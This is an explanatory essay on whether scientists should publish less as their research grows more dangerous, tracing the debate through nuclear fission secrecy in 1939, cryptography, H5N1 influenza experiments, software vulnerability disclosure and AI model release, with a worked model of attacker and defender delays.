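# Should research become less open as it becomes more dangerous? The argument in nuclear physics, cryptography, virology and artificial intelligence

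## What open research means and the ways it is restricted

Scientists normally publish what they find, and other scientists expect them to. Since the 1930s, researchers and officials in several fields have argued that scientists should share their results less freely as the technology they study becomes more dangerous. Physicists made this argument about nuclear fission, American intelligence officials about cryptography, biosecurity specialists about influenza viruses altered in the laboratory, and AI companies about their own models. In each field, someone then had to decide what to withhold, from whom and for how long.

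Two terms recur in these debates. *Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. An *information hazard*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In these debates, the concern is that someone will use correct results to cause harm.

### Why scientists publish

David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, places the shift from secrecy to openness in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Before then, alchemists hid their recipes, craftsmen guarded the "mysteries" of their trades, and merchants kept new trade routes to themselves. Centuries before the atomic bomb, medieval students of nature also made what is recognisably a safety argument, that knowledge which might bring power over material things should be withheld from the "vulgar multitude".

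David explains the change largely in economic terms. Princes paid natural philosophers to work at court but could not judge their increasingly mathematical work, so they relied on the philosophers' reputations among other experts. To earn such a reputation, philosophers had to show those experts their work. This led to a system that rewards priority, meaning being the first to make a discovery. Scientists can get credit for being first only by disclosing what they found, so openness is in their own interest. Disclosure also spares others from repeating finished work and lets them test a claim quickly.

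The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known description of this practice. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he named four norms that scientists hold one another to. He called one of them "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, findings come from social collaboration and belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. His example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues could admire his talent and even his modesty, and still feel he had failed in a duty.

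Openness also helps scientists catch errors. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts check each other's results, and he doubted that scientists were more honest than other people. When researchers restrict a paper, fewer people can check it, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed even when the restriction is justified.

Merton published in the year the United States began building the atomic bomb in secret, and he was describing an ideal. David likewise notes that scientists profess these norms whether or not they always follow them.

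### Degrees of openness

*Openness* here means how much of a piece of research is available, to whom, and how soon. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) treats these questions separately and lists options for each. One of its examples is voice-cloning software, which imitates a particular person's speech. The table below shows what the software's developers could share, and each row includes everything above it.

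| What they share | For a voice-cloning program | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a result | An announcement that the program exists | Everything, but knowing that it can be done |
| Result | How often the cloned voice fools listeners | Find a method |
| Method | A paper on the model's design and training | Gather recordings, write the code, train the model |
| Data | The training recordings | Write the code, train the model |
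| Code | The programs that build and train the model | Pay for the training |
| Working tool | An app that speaks any sentence in a chosen voice | Nothing |

AI developers can also release a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. This practice, known as *open weights*, falls between releasing code and releasing a tool.

Different research outputs help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a scientific insight matters most to skilled groups who had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. Publishing a paper without its code therefore stops amateurs but hardly slows a well-funded state.

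Even the bare fact in the top row can matter. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts people to a harmful possibility they had overlooked. How much people learn from the bare fact depends on what they already assume. Everyone expects software to contain flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that another exists. But every government learned from the explosion over Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work.

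Developers can release their work to everyone, to people who ask and pass a check, to organisations they have vetted in advance, or to an informal circle of colleagues. They can release it immediately, on a fixed date, after periodic reviews of the risk, or when an outside event makes waiting pointless, such as another group publishing the same thing.

Ordinary publication is only partly open, even before any restrictions on dangerous research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that few AI laboratories always released runnable systems, and that many papers came without the models, data and code needed to repeat the work easily. The reasons were often practical or commercial.

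### Forms of restriction

Eight forms of restriction appear in the cases that follow.

- *Private agreement.* Researchers or journal editors agree among themselves to hold results back. No law binds them, so a single refusal can undo the arrangement. Example: in 1940 American physicists and editors agreed to withhold papers on uranium fission.
- *Delay.* Researchers finish a paper and publish it later than they could. The whole result comes out in the end, and the restriction buys only time. Example: *Physical Review* received a paper on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941 and printed it in 1946.
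- *Classification.* A government gives information a legal status that makes disclosing it to unauthorised people an offence. The researcher cannot lift that status, even for work of their own. Example: the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted data on the manufacture of atomic weapons.
- *Prior review.* Authors submit a paper to an outside body before publication so that it can object or ask for changes. The review may be voluntary or compulsory, and the reviewers may or may not have the power to forbid publication. Example: in the 1980s some American cryptographers sent their papers to the National Security Agency under a voluntary scheme.
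- *Redaction.* Authors or editors remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. Readers learn what the researchers found but cannot easily repeat it. Example: in December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print two papers on H5N1 influenza in this form.
- *Export control.* A government requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreigners. Citizens may go on sharing the same material among themselves. Example: until 1996 the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition.
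- *Funding conditions.* A funder pays only if the researchers accept limits on what they do or publish. Anyone with another source of money escapes the limits. Example: in October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- *Staged release.* Developers release a result in steps, to chosen recipients first or in a weaker form first, with wider release later; the general name for this is *staged disclosure*. Each step gives them a chance to look for misuse before the next. Example: during 2019 OpenAI published successively larger versions of its text generator GPT-2.

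Companies also withhold results, usually for reasons unrelated to danger. David contrasts the open "Republic of Science" with a proprietary "Realm of Technology", where a firm keeps a discovery secret so that only it can profit. The scientists in both may have the same training and use the same methods. American law has long allowed trade secrets. Merton quotes an 1897 court ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". A trade secret protects its owner's advantage, whereas someone who restricts a result for safety wants to keep it from anyone who would misuse it, and so wants rivals to stay silent too.

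A company that withholds a method on safety grounds while selling the product built on it has at least two motives, safety and profit, and outsiders can rarely tell which was decisive. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances private, which is partly why they wanted established procedures for publication decisions.

Restricting publication also differs from banning the research. Results that scientists keep secret can still leak or be stolen. A ban prevents this by stopping the work, but then nobody gets the benefits or learns whether the fear was justified. In medical research, ethics boards review studies on human subjects before they begin and can stop them. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that early risk assessment in AI might likewise relieve some of the pressure on decisions about publication. They conceded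 that it would be hard, because much AI research produces general abilities with many possible uses. Funders can set conditions on the research itself or on its publication. The American funding pause of 2014 applied to experiments and left scientists free to publish work they had already done.

### Fission, encryption and influenza

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split. This fission releases energy and, on average, between two and three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of those neutrons that go on to cause another fission. If *k* is below 1 the chain reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor, and above 1 it grows as *k*ⁿ over *n* steps. With *k* = 2, the eightieth step alone would split about half a kilogram of uranium, roughly a millionth of a second after the start.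 A chain reaction is hard to sustain in natural uranium because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Reactor builders therefore slow the neutrons with a moderator, such as heavy water or very pure graphite, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Bomb builders must separate out the uranium-235 or use plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A laboratory measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons therefore had military value in 1940.

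Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976, removes that step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. In the RSA scheme of 1977, the public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large prime numbers, and an exponent *e*. The sender converts the message into a number *m* and transmits the remainder after dividing *m*ᵉ by *N*. The recipient reverses this with a private exponent, which is easy to calculate from the two primes. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find it without them at the key sizes in use, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. The security of bank transfers and private messages thus rests on a belief that certain mathematical problems are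 hard, and a new algorithm could weaken it everywhere at once. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor such numbers quickly on a large quantum computer. *Post-quantum cryptography* refers to encryption and signature methods meant to resist attack by such machines.

An influenza virus can be deadly without spreading well. H5N1, a bird virus, has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections since 2003, but nearly all of them caught it from animals. Epidemiologists measure spread by the average number of people whom each infected person infects, which works much like the physicists' *k*. An outbreak grows only while that number is above 1. For H5N1 in humans it has stayed far below 1, partly because the virus attaches best to molecules that are plentiful in birds and scarce in the human nose and throat. Researchers test whether a strain can travel through the air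 by putting healthy ferrets beside infected ones so that the animals share air but cannot touch. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, though a strain that spreads among them may not spread among humans. *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed experiments are those that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Defenders of these experiments want to know which mutations to watch for in the wild. Critics fear that a pathogen could escape in a laboratory accident, or that published results could show others how to make it.

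### How researchers disclose software flaws

Computer security has its own routine for handling dangerous findings, and AI researchers later borrowed much of its vocabulary. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the process. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker prepares a fix, or "patch", and users install it. Then the finder, the maker or both publish an account of the flaw, sometimes with code that demonstrates the attack. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in when a maker does not answer or when many products share the flaw.

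People in the field disagree about how long to wait, how much detail to print and whom to tell first. The practice used to be called "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC dropped the term because makers called it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, and finders called it irresponsible to take so long over the patch. Many finders therefore set a deadline, so that a maker cannot keep them quiet by doing nothing.

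Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted a "90 + 30" rule in 2021, which gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met the deadline, gave users another 30 to install the patch. In July 2025 the team said it would also name the maker and the product and give the dates within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). Companies that build a flawed component into their own products would then know to expect a fix.

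Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a flaw after warning the developer works well for software. A patch often takes only weeks to write, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw even if it had not been published.

AI has since changed the timing. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reported that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and that attackers could find them faster too. Attackers could also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which made the extra 30 days pointless. In November 2026 the team therefore moved to 90 days, whether or not a patch exists, with cuts to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It chose gradual cuts after software makers warned that a sudden one would expose users to unfixed flaws. Three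 days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI company's wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports from January 2027. It gave a similar reason, that other models will increasingly find the flaws that one model can find.

So in this field rising danger has led people to publish sooner. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it, and they are finding flaws faster. This reasoning holds only if someone can fix the flaw in time, and both organisations allow for cases where nobody can. Silvanovich says exceptions are still possible, like those Project Zero made for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws. Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a shared technical standard.

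## The argument for tightening, premise by premise

The physicist Leo Szilard was urging secrecy about nuclear chain reactions by 1935, and in its 2018 charter OpenAI said it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security. Few people who argue this way set out every step. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. Some research results make it much easier to do great harm.
2. The possible harm grows as the technology becomes more capable.
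3. Withholding a result delays the people who would misuse it.
4. Withholding it delays the people who would protect against misuse by less.
5. The scientific benefit lost is smaller than the harm avoided.
6. Someone can judge all this in time and make the restriction hold.

Therefore, as a technology becomes more dangerous, researchers should share their results less freely.

People debating openness usually focus on how dangerous a result is, which premises 1 and 2 cover. But whether withholding the result makes anyone safer depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which are about time.

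### Premise 1: some results make great harm easier

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several kinds of hazard. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from the idea alone, because a capable team that hears of using fission in a bomb may work out the details itself. An *attention hazard* can arise even from published facts. Someone looking for a way to do damage has many options to search through, and publicity about the most harmful ones shortens the search.

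Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An *enemy hazard* strengthens a particular opponent, as when a rival copies a country's new weapon. A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field puts dangerous abilities within more people's reach, whether or not there is an opponent.

Warning about a weapon can encourage others to develop it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that Japan began developing biological weapons after Western powers publicly renounced them, from which Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research institute RAND, al-Qaeda's deputy leader drew on articles in *Science* and leading medical journals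 for the group's anthrax work in 2001.

But al-Qaeda never managed to spread anthrax, and its failure illustrates the main objection to this premise, which is that information is rarely enough. An attacker also needs money, equipment and the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Only a state, or something like one, can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge of the design.

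In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, a paragraph of instructions would have endangered every city.

Lewis and colleagues reply that the other obstacles can shrink. Information can substitute for a resource that an attacker lacks, and a result that is harmless while some technique is expensive may become dangerous once the technique is cheap. They compare a weapon to a puzzle in which each missing piece matters less when more pieces are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish.

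A team of virologists tested this reasoning when it built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had bought commercially. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that specialists already knew this was possible, but news coverage then explained it to the public. He also notes that most groups able to assemble such fragments cannot make them, so suppliers could prevent much misuse by screening orders. When misuse requires a scarce material, governments can control access to that material instead of restricting publication.

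### Premise 2: the possible harm grows with capability

For Bostrom, danger depends on how much damage one incident does and how easily someone can cause it. The more destructive an incident would be, the harder it can be to cause and still threaten a civilisation. A technology can therefore become more dangerous by becoming more powerful, or by becoming cheaper and simpler while its power stays the same.

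In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected the balance between the benefits and risks of openness to change over time. He judged the near-term effects of openness mostly good, since free code and published methods spread useful tools faster. Close to the arrival of superintelligent AI, he thought, openness could tighten the race between developers and push them to drop any safety measure that slowed them down. Openness about safety techniques and developers' goals still looked desirable to him in the long run.

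The objection is that defenders also gain from capability. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use", because the ability that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it. Some researchers go further and treat danger as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who argued that text generators like GPT-2 were not dangerous and criticised OpenAI for withholding it. When his own team released a text generator, he conceded that such models were dangerous, but argued that this called for more openness, so that people could study them and guard against misuse.

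Socher's second argument is consistent. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves hold that a larger potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure on security, whether good or bad. Premise 2 therefore makes the decision about disclosure more important, but the argument needs other support to show whether disclosure helps or harms security.

### Premise 3: withholding delays misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether disclosing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. They call this the *offence–defence balance of knowledge*, and they identify two main factors on the attackers' side.

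One is *counterfactual possession*, the knowledge that people would obtain even if the original researchers withheld their result. Attackers might discover it themselves, depending on their expertise and money. They might get it from other attackers, so one discovery could reach many of them. Another research group might also publish it.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and to disregard the possibility that another laboratory will publish anyway. If every laboratory used that possibility as an excuse, all of them would publish. This is a good question for a journal or a professional society that can set a rule. But a single laboratory that withholds a result its rivals will publish next month still delays it by only a month.

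The other factor is how well attackers can absorb and apply what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand the scientific literature, how much of what they need the paper contains, and whether they can use defensive knowledge in attacks. For example, a University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and a detector to go with it. The articles that got past the detector were harder to recognise as fake than the rest, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to pick out the most convincing ones.

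Put together, these factors imply that publication makes most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. They are skilled enough to apply a result and not skilled enough to discover it. People below the zone cannot use the paper, and people above it do not need it. The zone's width depends on the result:

- If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, almost every competent group falls inside the zone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case".
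- If applying the result takes almost no skill, as with a ready-made program that exploits a software flaw, the zone reaches down to amateurs. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run attack programs that others wrote.

Sceptics answer that the attackers worth fearing will acquire dangerous knowledge anyway. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Swire (2004) adds in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that secrecy works badly where attackers can easily try again and again. An army may surprise its enemy once with a hidden minefield, but hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program until they learn how it works.

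Secrecy can even speed attackers up. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable and look harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts to suppress research can have the same effect, because a public quarrel over a paper draws attention to its contents.

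The reply is to count all the potential attackers, including the less able. Lewis and colleagues say researchers can safely share an easily found result if the threat is a few sophisticated groups, because those groups probably have it already. But if the threat is a large number of unskilled groups, many of them may never make even an easy discovery. The students at Brown showed that people with their training could rebuild GPT-2, which is weak evidence about what people without it could do. Delay also has some value against an attacker who will certainly succeed eventually, if protection arrives first. Measured delays have ranged from months to years.

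### Premise 4: withholding delays protection less

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with the same two factors for defenders, namely what defenders would have learned anyway and whether they can use what is published. A published result may give defenders an insight or only alert them to a problem. The alert helps little if the technology has one obvious misuse, but it helps a great deal if there are thousands of hidden weaknesses and someone has just found one. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well reach an insight alone, so withholding it harms them less than it harms a hospital or a small firm.

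They then add three factors that apply only to defence:

- *People.* How many more individuals or organisations would work on a solution if they knew about the problem?
- *Solutions.* Can a small change remove the weakness, or does it lie in the foundations of the system? Can anyone detect an attack, and would detection be enough to stop or deter it? Or is the attack so powerful that it overwhelms any defence?
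- *Distribution.* Can one organisation impose the fix centrally, or must millions of people act? Will they bother?

Software does well on most of these counts, but other systems do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Criminals have also used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's ability to recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up.

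Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint in the 1960s would have helped attackers almost exclusively, because it does not help anyone build a better bunker.

From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do net damage to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing in 2020, when AI misuse mostly meant fake text, voices and pictures. Models now also find software flaws, which can be fixed with a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors still apply, but some AI cases now resemble computer security.

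Botulinum toxin H is the most awkward case for this premise. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed. Lewis and colleagues observe that the lack of an antitoxin was also the best reason to get more laboratories working on one, and few could do so without the sequence. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and disputed the claim about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had slowed both the search for a treatment and the discovery that the alarm was probably exaggerated.

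Lewis and colleagues still defend restriction where the worst possible outcome is more severe. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that mousepox with one added gene killed vaccinated mice. Readers feared that someone might do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Lewis and colleagues think this result gave an attacker more of what they would need than the toxin sequence did, and threatened a far larger catastrophe, so disclosing it required a stronger justification. Yet some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

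Swire's model puts the help to each side in a two-by-two table and names each cell after a setting where it is typical.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source software |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Publishing is right for open source software and secrecy is right for military plans. The hard cases are in the bottom right, where both sides gain a lot from publication. The answer in those cases depends on how long withholding delays each side.

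### A worked illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that defenders need *F* years to build and distribute a defence if researchers publish a result, and *F* + *D* years if they withhold it. Withholding keeps the result from attackers for *L* years. Attackers can act as soon as they have the result, and the defence stops them completely once it is in place.

If researchers publish, attackers have the result at once and people are exposed for *F* years. If researchers withhold it, the danger begins after *L* years and ends after *F* + *D*, so people are exposed for max(0, *F* + *D* − *L*) years. Withholding can therefore shorten the exposure only if it delays attackers (*L*) for longer than it delays defenders (*D*).

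| Invented case | *F* | *D* | *L* | Years exposed if published | Years exposed if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pathogen | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Secrecy lengthens the exposure from the software flaw from about five weeks to about five months, because attackers find the flaw anyway while the maker, who could have fixed it quickly, doesn't know about it. For the pathogen, secrecy eliminates the exposure because the defence is ready by the time attackers learn the result.

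Now let each exposed year cause *H* units of harm. With *H* = 10, publishing the software flaw causes 1 unit of harm and withholding it causes 4. With *H* = 1,000, the figures are 100 and 400. Publishing is still safer when the flaw is a hundred times more dangerous, and the extra harm from withholding it rises from 3 units to 300. For the pathogen, the same increase makes withholding more valuable. So premise 2 supports tightening only when premises 3 and 4 hold, and greater danger is a stronger reason to publish when they fail.

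In practice, some attackers would rediscover a withheld result sooner than others. Suppose *F* is still 3 and *D* is still 1, but a hostile state would rediscover the result in six months while amateurs would need six years. Withholding then lengthens exposure to the state from 3 years to 3.5 and cuts exposure to the amateurs from 3 years to nothing. It is the better choice unless the state would do more than six times as much harm per year as the amateurs. With several kinds of attacker, the decision therefore depends on the relative sizes of the harms they would do, though not on the overall scale of those harms.

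There may also be no defence at all, as with nuclear weapons. Over 30 years, publication then leaves people exposed for all 30, while keeping the work secret for four years leaves them exposed for 26. *D* drops out because there is no defence to delay, so secrecy always shortens the exposure, though it never solves the problem.

### Telling defenders first

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between publication and silence by telling only defenders, which brings *D* close to zero. For the software flaw above, *F* stays at 0.1 and *L* at 0.2, but the exposure falls to zero, which is better than the result of either publication or complete silence. When *D* is zero, any delay to attackers is a gain, which explains why computer security settled on private reports to software makers.

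The outcome then depends on who receives the result. Leaving out someone who has to act raises *D* again for everyone that person protects, while including someone careless or hostile reduces *L*. A longer list of recipients makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Swire argues that a military can manage this because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to act. He thinks wider disclosure does better when many outsiders run the vulnerable system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make the outsiders install a fix.

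*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving defenders better access than attackers to AI with hacking skills, and describes how a developer could decide who gets access. The developer would judge potential recipients by how securely they can handle the model and how much others depend on them. Weak models would go to everyone, stronger ones to vetted users, and the strongest to a very small group, in the extreme case only the developer and governments. The proposal also describes the harm of excluding defenders. Attackers may get similar abilities by using open models that are nearly as good as the best ones, by stealing models or by building their own, and defenders without access would then fall further behind. Under the proposal's criteria, a small business would often have to wait, though it may need help more than a large company does.

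Anthropic already decides who counts as a defender. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and were using it to search their own code for flaws. In October the company opened three levels of access to security teams that apply and qualify, while its generally available models continued to block most cybersecurity work.

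A head start also has to be long enough for defenders to fix the flaws they find. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) that experts now see fixing flaws, not finding them, as the bottleneck. In the example, this means *F* is large. With *D* at zero, the exposure is *F* − *L*, so defenders who need six months for repairs and get a two-month lead are still exposed for four months.

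### Premise 5: the lost benefit is smaller

So far the calculation has covered only security. Let *B* be everything else the world loses when researchers withhold a result, in the same invented units as *H*. Withholding is worthwhile if *H* multiplied by the years of exposure avoided is greater than *B*. In the pathogen example, secrecy avoids three years of exposure, so if *B* is 60, withholding is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 20 units a year. Once these other losses are counted, greater danger becomes a reason to tighten, because a large enough harm will outweigh *B* as long as withholding makes people safer and *B* stays the same.

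But *B* may not stay constant, because a more capable technology usually has more good uses too. Many of the losses from restricting publication are also hard to measure. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left these losses out of their framework, but list what a full assessment would have to include: economic growth, scientific progress, better oversight of research spending, ties between countries, and civilian control of science. They say that even where publication harms security, its general benefits might outweigh the harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that closing AI research could give a few wealthy laboratories and countries disproportionate control over it.

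Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. Ignorance is dangerous too, and society may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for the hazards. He also describes a *norm hazard*, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken a fragile norm of truthful reporting. If they do, each restriction also harms later, unrelated research.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy fails even by military standards. As *thoughts on the weapon of openness* summarises his case, a country that turns to secret research may gain at first, but it loses scientific exchange and accumulates corruption hidden from outsiders, and eventually becomes weaker than if it had stayed open. He accepted that secrecy can be a very effective weapon in the short term, so his argument leaves room for temporary restrictions.

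A defender of premise 5 can reply that a restriction need not cover much. Esvelt suggests that the horsepox team could have published how well its virus worked as a vaccine without saying how they had obtained it. Bostrom's example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium. The technique might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, which hardly compensates for making bomb material easier to produce. The premise is plausible for details like these, which have few other uses. It is much weaker for basic AI research, which, as Bostrom notes, aims to find methods that work on many different problems.

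### Premise 6: someone can judge in time and make it hold

Whoever decides has to estimate *F*, *D*, *L*, *H* and *B* before anyone publishes, usually without knowing who the attackers are. Esvelt complains that experts typically discuss safety only after a hazardous result is public. His experience suggests that they can do it earlier. Before describing a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations, he and his colleagues consulted specialists from several fields. The specialists agreed that the method would be hard to misuse, because the genes spread slowly over generations, sequencing reveals them, and a second release can overwrite the first. The team published, and called for researchers in the field to disclose their plans in advance.

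The RAND framework would make such assessments routine. Researchers answer questions about hazards when they propose a project, again within its first eight weeks or at the latest by its midpoint, and at the end. They score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined score determines whether they publish freely, leave out details or, in rare cases, stop. This makes decisions more consistent, but the scores are still guesses about attackers' behaviour. The framework's designers also acknowledge that it relies on self-regulation, which can fail.

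The people who judge what to restrict may have interests of their own. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to limit this in AI. The lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert would decide together what to withhold. They would sign a public log showing what kind of material they had withheld and when they would reconsider. Others could then at least see that a restriction exists and contest it.

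Making a restriction hold is harder still, because one person who disagrees can release the result for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons are easy to make and that Szilard has to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics instead, thousands of dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some will guess the reason. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

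Temporary secrecy can be enough if a defence is coming. In the pathogen example, the secret had to last four years because a defence existed by then. If there were a nuclear weapon that was easy to make and no defence against it, the secret would have to be kept permanently.

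## Agreement among researchers: nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Bostrom's Szilard, who has to talk other physicists out of publishing, is partly based on fact. The real Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi Germany for England in 1933. He soon realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release enormous energy. He knew of no such element, but he began applying for patents on the idea in March 1934. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard persuaded the British government to keep one of the patents secret by warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

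In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains Szilard's use of a patent for secrecy as a way to get the government's attention. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown, and officials would then have to examine the idea. Szilard gave a different motive in his 1936 correspondence with John Cockcroft, a Cambridge physicist. He wrote that scientists might use patents, without profiting from them, to gain some influence over "a socially dangerous development". MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

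In 1935 Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted money from the patents, and found scientific secrecy alien.

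They were right about the physics, because none of the mechanisms he then had in mind could work. In 1936 he told Cockcroft that he was withholding some of his measurements because one implication was "rather frightening". He thought they might point to a particle made of four neutrons, but no such stable particle exists. His early secrecy therefore probably protected a mistake, although he offered to discuss the measurements privately with a few colleagues.

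By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and he cancelled the request.

### The campaign of 1939

Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, or how many. Szilard, by now in New York, wanted physicists to keep the result from Germany if the number was more than one. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to put this to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived there from Italy. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard thought afterwards that he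 and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unproven danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote a very tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist. He explained that bombs might be possible if each fission released more than one neutron. He said that some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing, that they had decided nothing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. So Joliot knew that he had a famous competitor who would presumably publish. When weeks passed without a cable, his group assumed that Szilard had dropped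 the idea.

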